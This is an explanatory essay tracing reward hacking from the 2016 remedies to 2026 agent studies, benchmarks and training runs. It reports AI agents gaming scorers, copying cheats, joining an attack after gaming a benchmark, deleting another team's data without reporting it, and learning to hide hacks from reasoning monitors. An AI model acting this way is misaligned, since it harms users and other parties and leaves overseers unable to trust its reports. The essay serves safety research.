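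There is weak evidence for a general tendency of this sort. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more on agentic tasks also more often make up plausible-sounding answers to impossible questions, such as ones about software that does not exist. The paper cautions that something else, such as a developer's priorities, could cause both.

Cheating can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

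| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

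The 33 per cent figure is open to challenge because Vaid had told those agents that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests, which comes close to permission to cheat. The gap between 70 and 32 per cent is harder to dismiss, because the agents faced a new problem with nothing in the record to copy. But they went from cheating to more cheating, and the experiments do not show them moving on to sabotage or seeking power.

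In July 2026, outside any designed study, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. The attack grew out of efforts to game a benchmark's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Karnofsky's 2016 example of an Atari player that tampers with its score looks prescient after the attack. The attack's implications for the agents' wider aims are less clear. The agents may have become generally worse, as the Anthropic studies would suggest, or they may have been pursuing a test result all along, with the ability to go much further for it than the boat in the 2016 video game. Reward hacking is dangerous even in the second case, where the agents' aims haven't changed.

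### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking in 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

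| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought reward hacking "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". The table doesn't fit a simple version of that forecast, since the models that cheat least are among the most capable. The most likely reason is that some developers have worked harder on the problem. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so how a company trains a particular model seems to matter a great deal.

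This is encouraging, but 0.8 per cent is not very low for a system that many people use all day. A success rate of 99.2 per cent is about 2.1 on Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale of nines, while Critch's million-use example needed about 6.2. The comparison is rough, because everyday tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheats would be far from catastrophic. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that companies can't train on them, but a model may still behave better when it recognises a test. MIRI's old objection also applies, since the sandwich robot's record was perfect until it could reach the button.

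Cawley (2026), in the newspaper article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is the transfer premise of the bet. The Anthropic studies give it some support, though a cheating rate alone doesn't show whether a model is cutting corners or has a more serious fault.

The meaning of the term has also widened. In Faisal's example of a cheating run, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. In 2016 that would have been called a side effect, like knocking over the vase. Gray Swan's category also includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, so it covers parts of at least two of the original problems.

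### The penalty that taught silence

Many developers hope to catch cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a cautionary case. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning itself.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during the run, while words about hacking became 61 per cent rarer. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

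If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61 per cent improvement even though the cheating had got worse.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) had already described a framework for working out when a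 developer can safely train on that reasoning.

Google's result is in one way more worrying than the 2016 paper's warning about agents that recognize trip wires, because it doesn't require a cunning agent. The penalty lowered the reward for open admissions, so ordinary training produced fewer of them. Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning may reveal little. In *Why do models task game*, models that misreported their work often wrote nothing about a plan to deceive anyone, and a typical line only introduced a summary of what the model had done.

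### What became of the 2016 remedies

Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies for reward hacking. Most of the ones with clear counterparts today are the least specific.

| Remedy in 2016 | Closest counterpart by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learn a reward in advance and then fix it | The reward models in RLHF, although the Pong agent of 2017 showed that fixing one too early can fail |
| Combine several rewards | Training that mixes human preferences, written principles and automatic tests |
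| Engineer carefully and isolate the agent from its reward | Sandboxes, which did not contain the agents in the July attack |
| Make the reward an active opponent that looks for cheating | AI reviewers and monitors, in a looser form |
| Set trip wires | Test scenarios like Gray Swan's, though these are diagnostic and don't stop an agent at work |
| Train against deliberately misleading inputs | Adversarial training, with the weaknesses that the Go experiments exposed |
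| Cap the reward | Pass-or-fail software tests, which limit the prize but not the cheating |
| Reward the agent's plans before it acts on them | No clear counterpart |
| Keep the agent from understanding how its reward works | No clear counterpart |
| Make the agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world | No clear counterpart |

The 2016 paper had already identified several of the weaknesses. It pointed out that a cap on reward would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, and that an opponent checking the agent would have to be more powerful than the agent "in a somewhat subtle sense". Companies now use AI to check AI on a large scale, but even a correct verdict may achieve little, because a third of the agents in Vaid's study cheated even though the reviewers had rejected the cheat.

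One can read this history as a success for the people who chose the problem. They expected it to matter more as agents became more capable, and it now affects the leading systems of several companies. The general causes they named also remain, since scores stand in for goals that nobody can fully specify and agents get rewards from mechanisms they can tamper with. On that reading, the decline in cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is what a mature field of research should produce.

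But much of the useful work seems to have started over with language models. The agents of 2016 hardly used written reasoning, so no one could have studied the effects of penalizing it. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper, whose authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, says that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

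Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of a model's safety-relevant behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training on text and from fine-tuning on examples. The researchers had not expected this result and do not claim that it applies to other companies' models. If it does, the 2016 emphasis on rewards would explain less about how models behave than its proponents hoped.

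On balance, reward hacking has persisted in today's agents, but most of the specific remedies have not carried over. Human feedback is the main exception, though it also created new ways to earn reward by appearing to do well. A researcher who spent 2017 designing better scores for racing games would have learned a useful distrust of scores, but would have had to learn nearly everything else about today's agents from scratch.

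Amodei's "empirical feedback loop" carried over to the new technology. He and Clark could see what was wrong by watching the boat, and Google could see it by comparing two training runs. Both methods depend on somebody recognising a cheat in the finished work, and AISI already treats its counts of cheats as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.
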